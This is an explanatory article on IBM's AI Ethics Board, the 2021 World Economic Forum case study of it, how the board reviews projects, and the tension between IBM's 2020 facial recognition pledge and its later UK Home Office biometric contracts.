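# IBM's AI Ethics Board and the World Economic Forum's 2021 Case Study

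## The 2021 case study: its origin, contents and reception

IBM's AI Ethics Board is a committee of senior staff at IBM, the American technology company. The board sets the company's policy on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and rules on projects that carry ethical risk. IBM promised such a board in 2016 and gave it a mandate in 2019. In 2021, two institutions outside the company published a study of the board and the arrangements around it.

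*Responsible Use of Technology: The IBM Case Study* is a white paper on how IBM tries to turn ethical principles into company procedure. The World Economic Forum, an international organisation that brings companies and governments together and holds the yearly meeting at Davos, wrote it with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California and released it on 28 September 2021. IBM was both the subject of the study and a source of information for it, and the timeline in the authors' own article about the study is credited to IBM. In the abstract, the Forum hopes that other organisations will adopt similar practices and invites "discussion and evaluation" of IBM's methods.

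### A series about companies that had made progress

The IBM paper was the second in a series, after the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology: The Microsoft Case Study*, published in February 2021. Both belong to a Forum project that began in 2018 with help from Salesforce, a business software company. Salesforce lent the Forum two employees and paid them to lead the project full-time. Daniel Lim, a design director at Salesforce, took over as lead in the second year. Microsoft was an early member of the project.

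The project's members thought that many organisations had written ethical principles for technology but few had worked out how to apply them. *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), a World Economic Forum article about the Microsoft study, calls this the "intention-action gap". In a 2021 IBM survey, which Government Technology published as sponsored content, 75% of executives ranked AI ethics as important, but fewer than 20% strongly agreed that their organisation's conduct matched its stated principles.

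Lim told Salesforce's writers that the group started the case studies "to highlight organizations that were doing something substantive". So the group picked companies because it already believed they had made progress. Such studies can show how a company arranges its ethics work, but not whether the arrangement caused the progress, since nobody looked for a company that had set up the same committees and made no progress.

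### From forty colleagues to a board

Lim and Brian Green, the Markkula Center's director of technology ethics, told IBM's story in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), an article published on the Forum's website the day the case study came out. Their account begins in 2015, when Francesca Rossi joined IBM with a mandate to work on AI ethics and convened 40 colleagues to explore the subject. They say the group's first product was a paper they call *Learning to trust AI systems*.

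IBM published that paper in September 2016, and it names only one author, Guruduth Banavar, then a vice-president of IBM Research. *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* committed the company to five things: an internal "Cognitive Ethics Board" ("cognitive computing" was IBM's preferred term for AI at the time); a company-wide curriculum on ethical development; a multidisciplinary research programme; participation in industry, government and scientific initiatives on AI ethics; and regular IBM-hosted meetings with academics, policymakers, campaigners and business leaders. The paper also recommends more concrete practices, such as making an ethics advisor's assessment part of product management and testing products in the field for ethical problems before releasing them widely. Banavar also wanted the industry to watch the track record of its government and private buyers.

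The case study words the commitments slightly differently. In 2016 the board was to "discuss, advise and guide". *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021), a summary of the white paper by the philosopher Marianna Ganapini for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes the later version. It adds "eventually govern" in brackets and extends the board's concern to AI systems "by IBM and its clients". Neither phrase is in Banavar's list. The additions make the original promise look closer to the later board than it was, because IBM had at first committed itself to an advisory body.

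The next step was the Principles for Trust and Transparency, which IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust* dates to 2018. There are three of them, here as Dobrin and Montgomery state them in an article for IBM's newsroom (Seth Dobrin was IBM's chief AI officer, Christina Montgomery its chief privacy officer):

1. The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence.
2. Data, and the insights that come from data, belong to their creator.
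3. Powerful new technologies such as AI must be transparent and explainable, and must mitigate harmful and inappropriate bias.

The principle about data is mostly a promise to customers. IBM presents the principles as a guide to its handling of "client data and insights", and a bank or retailer that hires IBM will want to know that it still owns its records. The wording leaves unclear what the people in those records own.

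Rossi and Montgomery have chaired the AI Ethics Board together since 2019, according to Ganapini's summary, three years after Banavar's paper promised one. (That was the position in 2021; IBM has since renamed the board and reworded the principles.)

### Trusting employees

Green and Lim draw three lessons from IBM's experience. The first is that a company should trust its employees to think and act ethically. They reason that no central board could oversee all of IBM's more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries, so other people have to do much of the work.

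The structure has four parts. The Policy Advisory Committee, made up of IBM's most senior executives, oversees the board. The AI Ethics Board makes policy and decides hard cases. Focal points are employees in each business unit who first check projects for ethical risk and refer the serious ones to the board. The advocacy network consists of employee volunteers who promote IBM's technology ethics among their colleagues.

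Green and Lim's article covers only the board, the focal points and the network, and reports only that the focal points have official roles in supporting their business units on ethics. Later descriptions, such as IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, add the committee at the top and the focal points' job of passing cases upwards. CEDA's *Operationalising responsible AI*, an Australian publication, calls the committee the "Privacy Advisory Committee", so its name may have changed.

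"Trust" is a slightly odd word for this, since IBM was training every employee in its ethical method and every business unit had to adopt it. Dobrin and Montgomery describe the board as having "centralized governance and decision-making authority". Green and Lim's recommendation looks more like delegation under supervision, which is probably the more useful advice for a large company.

### Putting principles into operation

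Green and Lim observe that any organisation can make ethical commitments, but the commitments become real only when somebody puts them into operation. IBM uses five "pillars", the properties that trustworthy AI must have, to turn its principles into code. Its research division also built five open-source toolkits. The table matches toolkits to pillars as Ganapini does, and its toolkit descriptions come from Green and Lim.

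| Pillar | What it requires | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | When AI plays a part in a decision, people can learn the reasons for it | AI Explainability 360: eight algorithms that make machine-learning models easier to explain |
| Fairness | The system avoids discrimination and unequal treatment | AI Fairness 360: 70 measures of fairness and 10 algorithms that reduce bias |
| Robustness | The system withstands adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to make it fail | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: a large set of defences against such attacks |
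| Transparency | Developers document the key facts about a model | AI FactSheets 360: a method, with examples, for collecting those facts in one place. Uncertainty Quantification 360: tests of how reliable a model's predictions are |
| Privacy | Companies collect only necessary data, and consumers have clear controls over its use | None in either account |

Explainability concerns why a system made a particular decision, such as turning down an applicant, while transparency concerns the model as a whole. On transparency, Dobrin and Montgomery compare a factsheet to the nutrition label on food.

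Outsiders can check the toolkits more easily than any other part of IBM's programme, because anyone can download and test them. But developers still have to make the ethical judgements. A developer with 70 measures of fairness has to choose the one that suits a system for, say, sorting job applications, and then decide how much unfairness is too much. Green and Lim don't report how many of IBM's own products had been tested with the toolkits.

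IBM calls its wider method "ethics by design": its developers are to build the pillars into a product from the design stage on. Ganapini understands this to reach beyond the first design. Developers should also consider what will follow once the technology is in use and how people might misuse it, and in some cases the company may have to redesign the technology or change it altogether. (The Forum and the Markkula Center had used the same phrase nine months earlier as the title of a paper with the consultancy Deloitte, the World Economic Forum's *Ethics by Design* (2020), but that paper deals with the shape of organisations more than of products.)

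Ganapini reports six practical steps under this heading, and they are looser than the definition. Two are repeated training in ethics-sensitive design and work on diversity and inclusion in the workplace. The other four are directed outside the company: conversations with civil society groups, partnerships with universities, advice to governments and projects for social good. All of them may be worth doing, but a university partnership doesn't change a design, so an engineer who wanted to know what to do differently with the next product would have to look to the training and the toolkits.

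### Aiming for broad impact

Green and Lim's remaining lesson, that a company should aim for broad impact, also concerns outward-facing work. They reason that technology companies' reputations are linked and that the industry as a whole affects society, so a company has reason to care about what happens outside it.

Green and Lim's examples vary in relevance. IBM was a founding member of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, and signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 Vatican initiative. It also set up a technology ethics laboratory with the University of Notre Dame. Green and Lim also count P-TECH, a programme that gives high school students job skills, an IBM mentor and a route to a free associate's degree. P-TECH began in 2011, four years before Rossi joined IBM. It may well be a good programme, but its connection to making AI ethical is unclear.

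According to Green and Lim, IBM spends money on this work to educate the public, so that people make better decisions about AI; to hear about harms sooner, so that it can react; and because it is committed to using AI for the world's benefit. These are IBM's motives as IBM would describe them, and the article gives no others. A commercial motive would be an obvious addition, since IBM sells AI to customers who worry about these questions.

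### What kind of evidence this is

Green and Lim mostly describe structures, explaining who has which role, what the toolkits contain and which alliances IBM has joined. They do not say how many projects the board had examined, changed or stopped, and neither does Ganapini in her summary. The nearest thing to a result is her remark that IBM had shown itself willing to rethink its facial recognition software. Green and Lim leave measurement to the future, writing that as more organisations share their experience, "there might be ways to measure their successes and failures".

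The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics was less careful when it announced the study that day in *Ethics Center, WEF Help Firms Operationalize Ethics in Technology* (2021). It declared that there was now "a clear and proven pathway towards responsible, ethical technology", but Green's own article does not support the word "proven". The Center also named IBM as a creator of the model, along with the Forum and itself, which is strange because IBM was the subject of the study. Green was more modest in the announcement, saying that IBM would still face difficult challenges but was keeping its eyes open for them.

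The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology: The Salesforce Case Study* (2022), the third paper in the series, gives some idea of how the series works. It was produced in collaboration with Salesforce employees and examines the company's ethics resources. Two of its four lead authors were on Salesforce's staff. The division of labour with IBM may have been different, but the Salesforce paper does state that Microsoft and IBM had "participated" in the series.

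They add that in each case, IBM's included, "it was a stumble that led each company towards further growth". They describe Salesforce's stumble at some length. In 2018 employees wrote an open letter to the chief executive against a contract with US Customs and Border Protection, which was then in the news for separating migrant families, and the company's ethics office grew out of that letter. Green and Lim's article has no such episode for IBM. Their history goes from Rossi's arrival to the paper and then to the board, with nothing going wrong. Ganapini mentions that IBM was trying to learn from "past mistakes" but doesn't name one. Without a named mistake, readers can't apply the obvious test of a safeguard, which is to ask whether the board would have caught the last failure.

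### IBM's ties to the Forum

IBM and the Forum knew each other well by 2021. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, hosted a panel on AI regulation at Davos in January 2020. BusinessLIVE's *IBM spearheading AI regulation and ethics debate at Davos* (2020) observed that leading this debate gave IBM a chance to be seen again as a leader in cutting-edge technology, for the first time in years.

A year later, on 28 January 2021, the Forum launched the Global AI Action Alliance, which brought together more than 100 companies, governments, non-profits and academics. Rometty's successor, Arvind Krishna, co-chaired its steering committee. The World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) includes a brief in which IBM pledges to "open source" its approach to AI ethics through the alliance. IBM would share the governance structure by which it evaluates uses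 of technology, and would offer related consulting expertise. Eight months later, the Forum published a study of much the same governance structure. IBM had thus already announced that it would spread this material through the Forum, though the pledge and the study may have been separate pieces of work, and none of this shows that IBM paid for the study or edited it. Green and Lim openly list the alliance and two other Forum councils among IBM's good works, as examples of its broad impact.

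IBM's relationship with the World Economic Forum continued after the case study. A senior vice-president of IBM Consulting co-signed the foreword to the Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024).

### How readers received it

IBM read the study as an endorsement. In the newsroom article, Dobrin and Montgomery, who co-chaired the board under study, wrote that it "affirms IBM's leadership in trustworthy AI". They also recommended several IBM products and ended by calling IBM "the partner that businesses need right now". In its 2021 report on environmental, social and governance matters, IBM went further, saying that the Forum and the Markkula Center had "recognized IBM as an AI ethics leader".

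The Forum's abstract contains no ranking or award. IBM didn't invent the idea of recognition, though: *3 Lessons From IBM on Designing Responsible, Ethical AI*, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' notice, describes the study as recognising IBM's "leadership as a trusted, responsible technology company". However, the project chose companies that it already thought were ahead, so the paper's description of IBM as a leader repeats the project's reason for choosing it.

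The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, which IBM co-founded, recommended the paper as an "independent case study". The lab also noted with pleasure that the study treats the lab's founding in 2020 as a key moment in IBM's history. "Independent" is fair in the narrow sense that IBM owns neither publisher, but it is harder to defend in a wider sense because Krishna heads a Forum alliance.

Some organizations outside IBM's circle used the paper as an example to follow. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted in *The Future of AI is Responsible AI* that Channel News Asia had cited it, and AI4Europe's *Responsible Use of Technology* lists it in a catalogue of educational material, with the Forum's abstract. Fortune's profile of Rossi that December gave the same account of a board, followed by training in ethics by design for 345,000 employees (Fortune, 2021).

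Ganapini's response is the most searching of these. She too had a tie to IBM, as she was then working with a research team under Rossi, and a note at the top of her summary declares this as a conflict of interest. She admired what she read and thought that IBM had taken the lead among private companies. But she argued that no company can become fully trustworthy by its own efforts, because that also takes clear legislation, an informed public and independent organisations with the means to audit it. The AI Ethics Board is not independent in this sense, since all its members work for IBM.

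## How IBM's AI Ethics Board reviews a project

Green and Lim explained who does what in IBM's ethics programme, but not what happens when a team at IBM wants to sell a client something risky. Three later accounts describe most of that procedure. Francesca Rossi, the board's co-chair, discussed it in a Carnegie Council podcast interview, *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (February 2022). Gartner, a research and advisory firm, published a case study of IBM's system on 20 September 2023, which IBM has summarised on its website. In November 2024, IBM (2024) published a report on the board's first five years. All three reach the public through IBM or its staff, and none follows a real project from start to finish. They agree on the outline, so the procedure seems to have been fairly stable over those years, at least as described.

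### From proposal to decision

According to Rossi, a team that wants to deliver something to a client has to talk to the focal point in its business unit, who is the "first filter". If the focal point sees little risk, the review ends there, but if there is enough risk, the whole board discusses the offering.

Gartner's version, as IBM reports it, has an extra stage. The focal point begins an assessment and settles low-risk cases alone, while a higher-risk case needs a formal risk assessment before it goes to the board. It is hard to tell whether IBM had added this stage by 2023 or Rossi had simply left it out of a conversation. The assessment has four criteria:

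- **Properties and intended use.** What is the technology for, who will use it, and could it harm anyone or violate their rights?
- **Legal compliance.** Will the project handle data safely and obey privacy law and the industry's regulations?
- **Earlier decisions.** What did the board decide in previous cases, and is this one of the uses that always need its approval?
- **Fit with the principles.** Does the project meet the standards in IBM's five pillars?

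By 2024 IBM had named the procedure the "Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment" and described its questions about use more fully. Reviewers consider what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether it has "unintended secondary uses" that could cause harm. Secondary uses matter because a client can buy a tool for one purpose and later find another use for it.

The criterion about earlier decisions works a little like precedent in a court. IBM (2023) told its online community in a notice about the Gartner study that all employees can see the results of the board's reviews. A team can therefore find out how a similar idea fared before it proposes its own, though people outside the company don't have access to the results.

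The first filter looks like the weak point, because a focal point works in the same business unit that hopes to make the sale, and the board depends on focal points to send it the difficult cases. The list of uses that always need approval helps by taking the choice away from the focal point, but IBM's summary doesn't include it. Still, Gartner credits the arrangement with finishing low-risk projects sooner and leaving the board more time for the rest, although IBM cites no figures for either.

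### Approval, conditions or refusal

Rossi describes three possible results. The board may approve the offering as it stands, or approve it on condition that the contract restricts how the client uses it. It may also refuse because the technology isn't good enough, the use is wrong, or the client is "not aligned to our values". Since the board can object to a client, IBM could sell a product to one buyer and withhold it from another.

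Christina Montgomery, the other co-chair at the time, said in an interview for SecurityWeek's *Ethical AI, Possibility or Pipe Dream?*, in about September 2022, that IBM may build technical restrictions into a product as well as choosing its buyers and contract terms. Technical restrictions are stronger than contractual ones because a client could break a contract without IBM noticing, but can't use a function that the engineers left out. IBM's accounts explain how the board sets limits, but not how anyone checks that clients keep to them.

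### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain asks IBM for a tool that ranks job applicants and wants it trained on ten years of the chain's hiring records.

The IBM team takes the idea to its focal point. The project needs a formal assessment because a hiring tool affects whether people get work. If the chain had wanted help sorting invoices instead, the focal point could probably have cleared the project immediately.

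The assessors start with the tool's properties and use. Recruiters will operate it, but the risk falls on applicants, who have no contract with IBM and may never learn that the tool exists. If the chain's recruiters used to pass over older applicants, a model that learns from their choices may do the same. The chain could also be tempted to put the tool to a second use, deciding which existing staff to dismiss.

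The assessors check the project against privacy law and, if the chain hires in New York City, the city's law on automated hiring tools. They also review earlier decisions and find that the board once allowed a similar tool as long as it only gave advice. Under the principles, AI is supposed to augment human intelligence, so a recruiter has to make the decision and needs to see why the tool ranked one applicant above another.

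The case then goes to the board. One member wants to refuse, because a recruiter with 2,000 applications will read only the top fifty, even if the contract calls for human judgement. Another replies that recruiters already skim, and that a tool with regular bias tests might be fairer than they are. The board approves the project with conditions. The contract forbids automatic rejections and any use on existing staff, and requires the chain to test the rankings for bias twice a year. IBM's engineers must make the tool show the reasons for its rankings and leave out any button for rejecting applicants in bulk. IBM won't sell the tool unless the chain accepts these terms.

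The worry about the top fifty survives all of these conditions, and a different board might reasonably have said no.

IBM has faced similar questions about its own staff. Jon Lester, its vice-president for HR technology, presented proposals to the board several times. In a collection of members' reflections that IBM published for the fifth anniversary, he says the rule for such tools is that "humans will continue to make decisions about humans".

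### Why division heads sit on the board

In September 2021 the board had about 20 members, all department leaders, according to a Reuters story, Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Rossi said that they represented every business division, including research, marketing, products and legal, and that IBM had chosen "the top people" so that they could carry out the board's decisions in their divisions. A more junior representative would have to persuade a boss first.

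The board did not always have this authority. Rossi told the Carnegie Council that at first it was "more like a way to discuss", and members mainly learned what AI ethics meant for their own work and what the others were doing. The board also had to write a glossary, because IBM staff around the world used the same terms to mean different things. Later IBM restructured the board so that it could make decisions and the divisions would adopt them. Rossi doesn't say when this happened. Reuters says IBM's ethics committee started in 2018, while IBM says the board received its mandate in 2019, so the mandate may have been the restructuring, or part of it.

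Choosing division heads has a drawback, since the people who judge risky projects also answer for their divisions' results. John Thomas, another member who wrote for the anniversary, leads teams that build AI systems for clients, and he says the board oversees those systems. Lester was about to join the board he had been bringing proposals to. Such members know exactly what they are judging, which is valuable, but they are not very independent of it.

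### The executives above and the compliance system alongside

The board decides cases, but the more senior Policy Advisory Committee oversees it. Montgomery and Rossi explain in an article for IBM that the committee helps set the company's strategy and tolerance for risk. They don't say whether it can overrule the board on a particular project. A project office under the chief privacy officer helps draw up the board's agendas and keeps the board informed about company strategy.

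The Integrated Governance Program is IBM's company-wide compliance system for data, privacy and AI, and it tracks the data sets and models that IBM builds and uses. It grew out of the company's privacy work. In 2022 the privacy office launched a system to manage machine-learning models and help IBM comply with regulations, but it ran separately from the board's work, according to IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*. The new program was meant to connect the two, and AI leads in the business units run it. The board contributes to its "AI Baseline", a set of principles common to regulations and voluntary commitments.

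IBM employees deal with the review process mainly through paperwork. In a case study by its Chief Privacy Office, IBM (2023) reports that each of its thousands of internal systems has an owner who is responsible for its compliance. The owner must complete an "Evidence Questionnaire" on how they followed ethics by design. For tools that handle workforce data, the office combined the legal and ethical requirements, including those of New York City's hiring law, into a single workflow.

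A compliance system may matter more often than a board meeting, because a board that considers a proposal once can't see how the model behaves two years later. The system can at least require someone to keep checking.

### The design against five questions

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five questions for any company that wants such a board: what it is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it has. The paper is mainly for companies at the forefront of AI development and focuses mostly on threats to people's lives and safety. IBM's board spends much of its time on client projects, so the paper doesn't closely match its work, but the questions still apply.

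IBM's AI Ethics Board interprets the company's principles, reviews products and services, and assesses risks, all of which the paper lists as options. The paper's other options include advising the board of directors and protecting whistleblowers. IBM's ethics board answers to executives, and IBM's *2023 ESG Report* describes a channel for employees to report misconduct but describes no role for the ethics board in it.

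The board is legally part of IBM. Schuett and colleagues see advantages in this, because insiders get information more easily and understand how the company works. But management can disband an internal board whenever it likes, nobody can enforce the board's decisions in court, and members have little protection if they argue for something unpopular. The board's decisions are therefore binding on IBM's divisions only for as long as senior management wants them to be.

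IBM does rather well on membership by the paper's standards. Most of the boards the paper compares have between 10 and 20 members, and senior people find it easier to influence decisions. However, division heads have other full-time work, and complicated cases take time. The paper also recommends that boards represent historically marginalised communities. IBM's nearest equivalent is its employee groups, some formed around a shared background, whose members help inform the board's positions through the advocacy network.

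Much less is public about how the board decides. Schuett and colleagues point out that rules that seem like formalities, such as the required majority or quorum, can push a board towards inaction. In early 2024 an interviewer asked Montgomery whether there was a vote or some way to call for a pause when IBM developed AI products. She answered "absolutely", but then talked about testing and improving technology and described no voting rule (Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider with Christina Montgomery* (2024)). Google disclosed more to Reuters, which reported that an ethics committee at Google's cloud unit had voted unanimously against a credit-scoring project.

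The board's resources include the project office and information from the focal points. IBM's accounts of the board mention no separate budget. An internal board may hardly need one, but the paper warns that a company can influence a board by funding it directly.

### Why IBM has no outside board

Rossi told the Carnegie Council that IBM had "consciously" decided against an external advisory board. She thought the company would learn more by working with many organisations, such as the United Nations and the European Commission, than by taking advice from "a fixed set of a few people".

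This argument has some merit. Google announced an external council in 2019 and shut it down a week later, after protests over some of its members. An advisory panel can also be mostly for show. But the organisations Rossi mentions have no say in whether IBM accepts a particular client, and she doesn't suggest that they see the cases. Their advice can improve IBM's policies, but it doesn't test IBM's decisions. IBM could consult widely and also include a few outsiders in its reviews.

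The main argument for outside members is their independence. According to Schuett and colleagues, an external board can put the public's interest before the company's, and a contract can require the company to follow the board's decisions, although they expect few companies to give up that much control. Outside members can also resign publicly. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The board hadn't prevented the announcement, but the resignations made its objection public. If IBM's board were overruled in a similar dispute, the public might never find out.

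Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution. But he didn't think they were realistic, and he preferred external oversight.

### Named decisions and missing numbers

The most detailed decision on record dates from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings, and the board declined. Montgomery told Reuters, in the story Euronews carried, that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because no database would retain people's photos. IBM's four listed criteria don't include whether a simpler method would be enough, but that question seems to have settled this case.

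Montgomery has given two other examples. She told SecurityWeek that IBM had been unwilling to build tools that tracked people to enforce quarantine, though she presented this as the company's choice and didn't mention a ruling by the board. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she told a US Senate subcommittee that the board was "central" to IBM's decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition.

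All three examples come from one of the board's own chairs, and in each IBM turned down work involving surveillance. They are decent evidence that IBM will sometimes refuse work, but they show little about the board's ordinary business. There is no named example of an approval with conditions, the outcome for which the procedure seems best suited.

IBM does not give the number of projects the board has reviewed, changed or refused in either its five-year report or its 2023 ESG report. It does report that it had trained more than 600 technology suppliers in ethics by the end of 2023. Its privacy and AI management system covers more than 5,500 applications and processes, according to IBM's *Building trust in AI*. The Integrated Governance Program's new data standards helped cut the time for clearing third-party data by an estimated 58%. On the same page, IBM gives the number of data sets and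 models approved for possible reuse as both more than 1,000 and more than 2,000.

A count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that the board is lenient or that teams drop doubtful ideas before review. The number of projects the board changed would be more useful, especially with a few examples of the conditions it imposed. IBM could publish this information without naming a client.

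## IBM's facial recognition promise and its government contracts

IBM's most specific ethical promise was about facial recognition. In June 2020 it told members of the US Congress that it no longer sold "general purpose" facial recognition software. Three years later it agreed to build a face-matching platform for the British government. Contracts and court records let readers compare the promise with what IBM did, which is hard to do for most of the ethics board's work.

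### A dataset meant to make facial recognition fairer

In January 2019, the year the board received its mandate, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of measurements of nearly a million photographed faces. A facial recognition system trained mostly on young, light-skinned faces will tend to make more mistakes with everyone else. The paper *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) showed that existing collections were unbalanced. In one widely used set, 77% of the faces were male and 81% had lighter skin. In another, almost 95% had lighter skin.

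The IBM researchers thought age, gender and skin colour were too crude to capture how faces differ. They applied ten "coding schemes" to each face, covering measures such as the distances between features, symmetry, contrast and estimated age. The photographs came from a public collection of 100 million uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Many carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture without paying.

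The photographer grants the licence, however, while the measurements describe the person in the picture. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr photos were scraped to train facial recognition software* (2019) reported that IBM had express consent from neither. Jessamyn West, a technologist who had taken 15 of the pictures, told Axios for *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) that she was less troubled by the use of her own photos than by "mission creep". IBM replied that the project was for research and that only verified researchers had access. It also said that people could opt out, but they first had to discover that they were in the set.

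IBM's principles already held that data belong to their creator. The photographers had at least given general permission through their licences, but the people they photographed had given none. Green and Lim leave this episode out of their history of IBM's ethics work, although it could well be one of the unnamed "past mistakes" in Ganapini's summary of the case study.

### The Illinois lawsuits

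Illinois's unusually strict Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to get a person's informed written consent before collecting a scan of their "face geometry". Tim Janecyk, an Illinois resident with a photo of himself on Flickr, filed *Janecyk v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2020) in a county court on 22 January 2020. Steven Vance, another Flickr user, sued in federal court. The two then pursued a class action together, seeking $5,000 for each wilful or reckless violation and $1,000 for each negligent one.

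IBM asked the federal judge, Charles Kocoras, to dismiss the case. It argued that the events had not happened mainly in Illinois, that the Illinois law was interfering with commerce elsewhere, and that the law exempts photographs. In *Vance v. IBM*, Kocoras (2020) found that the first two arguments depended on facts not yet established, such as where IBM had scanned the faces. He rejected the argument about photographs because the law protects measurements that can identify a person, however a company obtains them. He dismissed two of the seven claims on technical grounds and let the other five go ahead.

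A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that IBM had broken the law. The case ended before a court decided whether it had. Both sides agreed to end it, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces litigation means for biometric technologies*, and MLex's *Plaintiffs in US IBM facial-recognition privacy case agree to drop claims* confirms that the plaintiffs gave up their claims.

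Vance and Janecyk also sued companies that had obtained the dataset. They alleged that companies applied to IBM through an online questionnaire and that Microsoft downloaded the data to improve its products (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021). If that had been true, IBM's assurance about research would have meant little. But Microsoft and Amazon eventually won, and the courts found that their employees had not used the dataset to train or improve facial recognition technology. The courts also noted that neither company had made the face scans, a defence IBM could not have used because it had made them.

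Google's case lasted longest. According to CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset*, a court dismissed it in March 2024 and partly revived it that December. Google settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms.

### What IBM promised in June 2020

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress on 8 June 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd by a police officer. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, a blog post, reproduces his letter in full. Most of it concerns police reform and job training, but one paragraph contains two commitments on facial recognition:

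- The company had stopped offering "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software".
- It "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, to carry out mass surveillance or racial profiling, to violate basic human rights, or to do anything else at odds with IBM's values and principles.

Krishna called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" American law enforcement should use facial recognition, but he did not promise to stop selling to the police. He described AI as a powerful tool that can help police keep citizens safe, provided that it is tested for bias and the tests are audited.

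When reporters asked for details, an IBM representative said the company would no longer "market, sell or update" its facial recognition products but would support existing clients as needed (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reports that IBM also said it would stop developing and researching the technology.

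The press tended to describe the promise as broader than it was. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, wrote that IBM had "pulled out of the facial recognition game". His next sentence included the words "general purpose", but a reader could easily have missed their importance.

### One-to-many matching

IBM had set out its thinking in an earlier policy paper, *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, signed by Christina Montgomery, later co-chair of the ethics board, and Ryan Hagemann of the IBM Policy Lab. The paper distinguishes three technologies. Face detection finds a face in a picture without identifying anyone. Facial authentication, which is "one-to-one", compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Facial matching, which is "one-to-many", compares one face with a database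 of many to identify the person.

Montgomery and Hagemann opposed blanket bans on any of these. They wrote that one-to-many matching could aid searches for missing children and help investigators find suspects faster. They wanted law enforcement to publish regular reports on its use of the technology and to have people check the results. They ruled out using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

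In September 2020 IBM asked the US Commerce Department to restrict exports of one-to-many facial recognition systems, which it described as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling, or other violations" (quoted in CIOReviewIndia, *IBM Calls For Limiting Export Of Facial Recognition Software*, 2020). Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice-president, warned that such systems could pick dissidents out of a crowd (Shepardson, *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*, 2020). The controls IBM proposed would have covered high-resolution cameras as well as matching software (DT Next, *IBM calls for limiting export of facial recognition software*).

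IBM was asking for limits on sales to repressive governments, and probably did not mean Britain. But it had a British government customer, and it had now said publicly that one-to-many matching was the most dangerous kind of facial recognition.

### The Home Office contracts

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration, signed a £7 million contract with IBM in August 2020, two months after Krishna's letter and a year before the case study appeared. The contract was for the Law Enforcement Data Service, which was to give police a single point of access to several national databases. IBM would supply a platform and interface that also let officers search for matches using the Police National Database's biometric algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, which relies on reporting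 by NS Tech. The Home Office awarded the work by extending an existing contract, without a competitive tender.

Privacy International, a campaign group, objected that the service would give fast access to records, some possibly wrong, on about 12.6 million people, and could worsen the over-policing of migrants and ethnic minorities. The Home Office promised "very strict controls". The contract is fairly weak evidence that IBM broke its word, because IBM was giving police a way to reach an algorithm they already had.

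The second contract is a better test. IBM's British subsidiary beat one other bidder to build and run the Biometrics Matcher Platform, and the parties concluded the contract on 28 June 2023. The award notice from the Home Office (2023) divides the work into five stages:

1. IBM takes over the existing platform, which searches police fingerprint records for a match to a mark, such as one from a crime scene.
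2. It adds the other kinds of police fingerprint search, so that the Home Office can retire the old matching algorithm.
3. Immigration fingerprints and faces move to the platform. This stage installs the face algorithm and is "an enabler for Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement".
4. Further collections follow, including those of the passport office and the settlement scheme for EU citizens, and use the same face algorithm.
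5. The platform provides facial matching for law enforcement.

The contract lasts five years, with options for three more, so it could run until 2031. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* reports that the notice valued it at £65.7 million, a figure later corrected to £54.7 million. UKAuthority, a British public-sector technology publication, reports that the planned uses include visas, asylum claims, passports, border control, bail, police vetting and identifying victims.

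IBM's role in the matching is less clear. Under the contract, it provides the computing infrastructure and a "service bus", software that handles each request and connects it to a separate matching engine. The notice does not name the engine's maker, so IBM may be running another company's face algorithm. Krishna's first commitment covered only "IBM" software.

### Did IBM break its promise?

The charge of inconsistency came from Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Verge. It has three premises:

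1. IBM renounced general-purpose facial recognition in 2020.
2. The Home Office platform will do one-to-many matching.
3. IBM itself had called one-to-many matching the type most open to abuse.

Critics concluded from this that IBM had broken its promise. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK said that IBM was willing to "step over the body and memory of George Floyd" for a contract. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued more broadly that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, so IBM and every other company should stop selling it.

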